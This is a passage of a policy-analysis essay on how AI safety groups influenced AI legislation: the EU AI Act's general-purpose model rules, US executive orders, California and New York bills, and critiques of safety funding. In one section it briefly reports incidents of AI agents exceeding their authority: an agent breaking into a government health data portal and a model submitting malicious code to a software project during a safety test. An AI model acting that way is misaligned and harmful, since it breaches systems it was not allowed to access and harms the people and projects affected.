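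### Brussels: a gap, a deadline and many claimants

The European Commission designed the AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021, around uses of AI. Software that screens job applicants would face strict duties, for example, and a spam filter would not. The draft had no good place for a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model that could do both. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, raised this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, as did other stakeholders, according to Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Risto Uuk runs the institute's European policy work and helped shape the rules, so he has a stake in the story, but most of it consists of dated public steps:

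- In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment.
- France took over the chair in 2022 and advanced a proposal along those lines.
- In late 2022, at about the time of ChatGPT's release, the Council agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations.
- In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a tiered set of rules for the underlying models.
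- In December 2023 the Parliament, Council and Commission settled the final version.

Under that version, providers of GPAI models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

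Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises a September 2025 interview in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung with Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting inside the Commission. He said ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council was due to finish its text and created "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". The article cites as an example the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Legislators then added rules for general-purpose models to the nearly finished law because they wanted to pass it before their terms ended in spring 2024. Mazzini now favours stopping the Act or changing it substantially.

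Member states had been discussing the gap for a year before ChatGPT, which supports Uuk's claim that ChatGPT did not reveal it. Mazzini's account is more persuasive on the rules that passed, because the tiered system appeared only after ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the result a "hybrid" of rules for general-purpose AI and a framework largely about product safety, as one would expect of a late addition. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had a known problem and a partly developed proposal when the window opened, and the coming elections set the date it would close.

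The Future of Life Institute's 2021 submission therefore only partly passes the test of timing. The institute pointed out a gap, which is closer to what Knaggård calls problem brokering than to proposing a rule. Uuk's later work on the text would count as entrepreneurship, though his own account does not show which provisions would have been different without him.

Many others were also asking for rules on these models. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Mozilla led a policy brief, with more than 50 signatories, arguing that the Act must cover general-purpose AI and regulate its original developers as well as the companies using it. Several of these researchers are prominent critics of AI safety groups, and the brief emphasized harms that had already occurred. Legislators who wanted to regulate model developers could use either camp's arguments,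 so basic documentation duties would probably have passed without the safety groups. Those groups have a stronger claim to credit for the extra duties on the most capable models, which are closer to their own concerns.

Companies pushed the other way. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused big technology firms in its report *Byte by byte* (2023) of using privileged access to weaken the rules. In November 2023 France and Germany asked for the planned approach to these models to be withdrawn, arguing that it would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that at one point he had put the chance of agreement at "maybe 0% or 10%".

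Wang (2025) traces the negotiations in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* and concludes that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha won concessions that the large American companies had failed to get. Their own governments listened to them, and their arguments suited the EU's wish for technological independence. This is an undergraduate thesis and deserves only modest weight, but it is consistent with the French and German intervention. If Wang is right, the most effective entrepreneurs in the last six months of negotiations were opponents of strict rules.

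The GPAI duties took effect in August 2025. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped write. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, ordering models off the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

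Efforts to amend the Act in 2026 focused on other provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that talks on delaying parts of the Act broke down that spring, mainly over requirements for machinery and medical devices. In July, Uuk still gave 2 August as the date enforcement of the GPAI rules would begin.

### The turn against safety, and a second opening

By early 2025 the policy window that ChatGPT had opened was closing. At a summit in Paris that February, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape and announced €200 billion for AI, according to ORF Middle East. In Washington the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how senators tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by tying it to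 broadband funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Safety advocates had lost much of their access to the White House, but the specialists and draft proposals from 2023 remained.

The next window opened in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington afterwards, most visibly among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. The announcement fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden and revealed the possibility of greater harm. But unlike a natural disaster, it was a decision by a company that wanted regulation.

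On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). It targeted models with strong hacking abilities, which left out much of what worries AI safety groups. One advocate complained in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, had opened "a brief window of attention" while policymakers still worried about the wrong risks.

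Incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, then drew attention to the loss of human control. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and that Australia did not learn of it until September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during the institute's own test in July.

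The White House responded with another order and a nonbinding accord with AI companies on 29 September. The vice president presented them as a way to work with the industry instead of regulating it, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

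Congress had plenty of proposals but struggled to choose among them. Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the 2023 licensing framework, were pressing for a vote on an AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators wanted a compulsory "kill switch" or a ban on superintelligence, and Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Kingdon warned that a window can close because no single alternative emerges.

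After the Democrats won the midterms, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow |
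| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles the licensing that Alstott, Altman and the two senators had each proposed in 2023, long before this window opened. Three years of softening up may have helped, although nobody has shown that the Act's drafters used any of those texts. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but it would also make review mandatory, whereas companies can now decline it.

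More ambitious drafts were also available. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a forum post by a safety advocate (ethanelasky, 2026), lists the Center for AI Policy's model bill, a draft from ControlAI and a proposed treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, as some of these advocates also want to do. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer.

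Whether a federal law would override state laws is also undecided. The original FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July, would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not signed on to her new version. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but to enact a law they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

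Even the choice of testers is still undecided. People involved in drafting told ethanelasky that some versions would allow only for-profit companies to be independent verifiers, or would bar groups that take money from funders with ties to AI companies. The second condition could exclude any organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. These reports come from private conversations, and the wording could still change.

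## Objections to the influence and the replies to them

Proposals to exclude testers whose funders have ties to AI companies reflect a distrust that AI safety groups have faced since 2023. Critics say the groups distract Congress from harms AI already causes, that their proposed rules would help companies close to their funders, and that private donors should not pay the people who shape legislation. Some sympathisers object instead that the groups pushed for binding rules too early.

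### Attention to present harms

Two computer scientists made the best-known case that catastrophe crowds out everything else, in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. They were Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Together their remarks make an argument in four steps:

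1. Congress has little attention to spare for any technology. Venkatasubramanian described a sense that "we get one shot" before it moves on.
2. Open Philanthropy's grantees and fellows are steering that attention towards disasters that future AI systems might cause.
3. Rules written to prevent those disasters do little about bias, misinformation, copyright or privacy.
4. Congress will therefore leave present harms alone.

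Venkatasubramanian also called the feared disasters "speculative science fiction", but that is a separate dispute, since someone could think the danger is real and still worry that it takes up all of Congress's time. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Analysts can divide up that work, but Congress has limited time to consider all of these issues.

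Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, give the argument a philosophical basis. They accept that work on present and future harms could in theory inform each other, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. On that view, even a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out countless future generations outweighs any harm confined to the present, so longtermists can never treat the two as comparable. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on that calculation alone. But an AI catastrophe in the next decade would kill people who are alive now, so people can want governments to test advanced models without accepting longtermism.

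Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single style so that differences in wording would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

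The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fits the distraction argument, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

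These experiments tested members of the public who had just read a few headlines. A senator may worry about both kinds of harm but have time for only one hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

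Governments' actions are better evidence on that question, and the evidence is mixed. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. But Biden's executive order also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses, and the EU kept its duties for uses such as screening job applicants when it added rules for general-purpose models. Congress has never enacted the licensing system that Raji feared, but in May 2025 it enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent.

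Congress also took up AI more than once. It fought over state AI laws in 2025 and returned to the subject in 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Introducing a bill is easy, and most of these will fail. Congress may well be neglecting present harms, but its difficulty in passing any AI legislation explains that neglect at least as well as safety groups' warnings do.

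### Ties to the leading companies

Raji also objected that licensing would protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. Only a few firms could afford to comply, she said, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". On this argument, Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of those firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its grantees would be promoting rules that enriched them. The argument holds only if the ties exist and the rules favour the leading companies.

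Nobody disputes the ties, which Politico documented in 2023:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant the next year.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. RAND's Jason Matheny had joined the Anthropic trust that helps choose the board.
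- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said it held no equity from the OpenAI grant and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. These replies largely answer the charge of greed, but people can also be too trusting of a company run by their friends or relatives.

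Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the rules would help the leading companies. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would place costs on firms with "vast resources" and give an advantage to smaller ones, which would not have to comply because their systems are less dangerous. His reply is convincing for reporting and testing duties, but weaker for licensing, the proposal Raji had in mind. A reporting duty that starts at a very high level of computing power exempts most start-ups. A licence, however, also imposes a fixed cost on any company trying to catch up with the leaders, and OpenAI could pay it more easily than a challenger with a tenth of its revenue.

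The leading companies have not acted as if they all expected to gain from regulation. Altman recommended licensing in 2023, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". By 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation, while Anthropic was funding its opponents. Brockman would have little reason to fight rules that clearly protected OpenAI. Anthropic could still benefit from some rules, since a law requiring what it already does would cost it less than it would cost rivals that don't already comply.

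Suspicion of Anthropic grew in 2026. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Some overlap is unsurprising given the ties already on record, and a shared donor does not prove that Anthropic decides what these organisations say.

Several prominent safety advocates have since attacked Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November 2026 before the company's planned stock market listing, accuses it of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest recent grant. The Center for AI Safety, another grantee, announced its support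 in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). These critics seem unlikely to be a front for Anthropic. They also agree with part of Raji's objection, that a company can use safety rules to its own advantage.

### Private money and democratic choice

Voters can remove a senator but have no say over a foundation that pays the senator's AI adviser. The foundation can influence legislation without answering to anyone if it wants particular laws and the public does not know who is paying. Tim Stretton of POGO therefore told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a specific policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit its backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel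 lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a seemingly independent foundation.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals and does not direct fellows to particular offices. He also pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund fellows in Congress. Ideally, he said, offices would have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money then came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings have since shown who Horizon's main donors were, which belatedly meets part of Skaggs's demand.

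Stretton's rule would be difficult to apply to Horizon alone, because scientific societies also pay for many congressional fellows and have an obvious interest in research budgets. Disclosure is a more modest remedy and could apply to every sponsor.

It is also unclear how much influence the fellows have had. Müller and Spielkamp cite Max Katz, whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. They see evidence of a direct channel of influence in Schumer's later choice of Heinrich to help lead his work on AI. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is a more likely reason both for Schumer's choice and for Heinrich's interest in having a fellow. The case shows little more than that Open Philanthropy had access to an important office.

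David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has made a much broader accusation. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had traced more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors. That sum includes money for studying the risks, so not all of it went to advertising or lobbying. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is very weak evidence about the effect of donations.

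Surveys from the time suggest that donors did not create most of the distrust. The people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want the public more involved in AI policy, concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about existential risk had not mobilised people for long. Concern rose when messages focused on jobs, relationships and mental health. Matthew Adelstein, a student who blogs about effective altruism, made the same point to Roytburg and added that wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it.

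By September 2026 more of the public feared extinction. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. By then Anthropic had restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and the heads of the leading companies were issuing warnings themselves, so people had reasons for concern that did not depend on donors. That month the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling seemed to grow after these attacks began.

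The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the people who policed disinformation on social media. It criticises the head of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for supporting open borders, but that view has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate. Its concern about a few like-minded experts overseeing an industry is more serious, particularly as Congress considers placing evaluators inside AI companies.

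Industry groups also spend heavily, and on some measures far more. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), while Horizon's donors had given it about $10 million a year. The consumer group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, overwhelmingly for corporate interests (Moore, *AI Boom on K Street*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

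Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". This was plainly an exaggeration, since Anthropic accounts for part of POGO's total and safety donors were by then spending tens of millions of dollars on elections. Fortune (2026) reports that in one Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, safety groups spent $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Micah Lasher, whom neither side backed, won the primary and told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

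Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It has faced a more serious complaint about secrecy than Horizon, which names its fellows on its website. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

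This money bought less than its donors hoped. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and finds that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. The candidates they backed in safe seats won, but would have won anyway.

Safety groups can reasonably defend their influence by pointing to the size of industry spending, since without them officials would hear mostly from companies. This does not answer Skaggs's objection, because a legislator should know who pays an adviser however much the other side spends. Public concern about AI does not settle the matter either. Polls may show that most voters want regulation without showing whether they want licences, outside audits or a limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow. A few well-funded specialists can still have far more influence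 than voters on those choices.

### The cost of moving early

Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked at the AI policy think tank KIRA, shares the safety groups' belief that the risks are real, but argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the groups had misjudged their timing. ChatGPT opened a policy window before AI could do most of the things that worried them. To win support for strict rules, they had to describe dangers vividly, and officials remembered the frightening scenarios but not the caveats. When evidence later suggested that AI's help with making pathogens was still limited, advocates who had stressed that danger lost credibility.

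Early rules also bring immediate paperwork and delay, while their benefit is that disasters don't happen, so opponents find it easy to organise. Leicht's main example was SB 1047, a California bill that critics fought even after its supporters made major concessions. He expected the same opponents to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and which arguments worked. He thought the groups should have concentrated on building institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which attracted less resistance and could speak with authority when a better moment came.

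State legislation soon put this prediction to the test.

| Bill | Outcome | Main requirements for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and exposure to state lawsuits over catastrophic harm |
| SB 53, California | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports to the state, and protection for whistleblowers |
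| RAISE Act, New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Published safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents |

Leicht was right that lighter rules would meet less resistance, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to disclose what they do. But SB 1047 did not make the next bill impossible. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report supported disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put these ideas into SB 53. The failed bill had kept the subject on California's agenda and made a disclosure law look moderate, much as softening up does in Kingdon's theory. California might have passed something similar without it, but the lasting damage Leicht feared was not evident a year later.

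His prediction that opponents would organise was more accurate. The super PAC Leading the Future made Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, one of its early targets, and he lost his race for Congress. The group says it wants a national framework for AI, which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Attempts to stop them had already failed twice in Congress in 2025.

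Institutions have a mixed record as well. The British institute survived a change of government, but the American one lost its name and much of its purpose after Trump took office. The EU's binding rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule despite strong opposition. A measure's survival seems to depend more on how easily a new government can undo it than on whether it creates an institution or a rule. A minister can redirect an institute almost as quickly as a president can revoke an order, whereas changing the AI Act requires agreement among several EU institutions.

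Leicht acknowledged that his argument depended on risks growing fairly smoothly, with visible warnings along the way. If 2023 had been the only chance, he wrote, advocates should have pushed harder. His view therefore conflicts with Venkatasubramanian's premise that Congress gives a technology one shot. The return of AI to the agenda in 2026 supports Leicht and weakens the case that attention to catastrophe permanently crowded out attention to present harms.

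In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommends using the time between windows to make better arguments and also to find measures that governments want for other reasons. A government that monitors AI capabilities, for example, can use the results for national security and economic policy. She also advises drafting rules that have no chance of passing now, so that they are ready when interest returns. This is compatible with Leicht's argument, because a draft that nobody is trying to pass gives opponents little to organise against.

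gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, uses Kingdon's theory to make the case for preparing before a crisis. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal from months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a government commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. All three are successes, so they do not show how often prepared proposals go nowhere. The PATRIOT Act is also a reminder that legislators may pass a ready-made proposal in a crisis with little scrutiny.

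As gabsherm acknowledges, each of these proposals came through relationships inside government. Outside groups would need to earn the trust of congressional staff years in advance, and that trust would give them the kind of access that worried Stretton and Skaggs.
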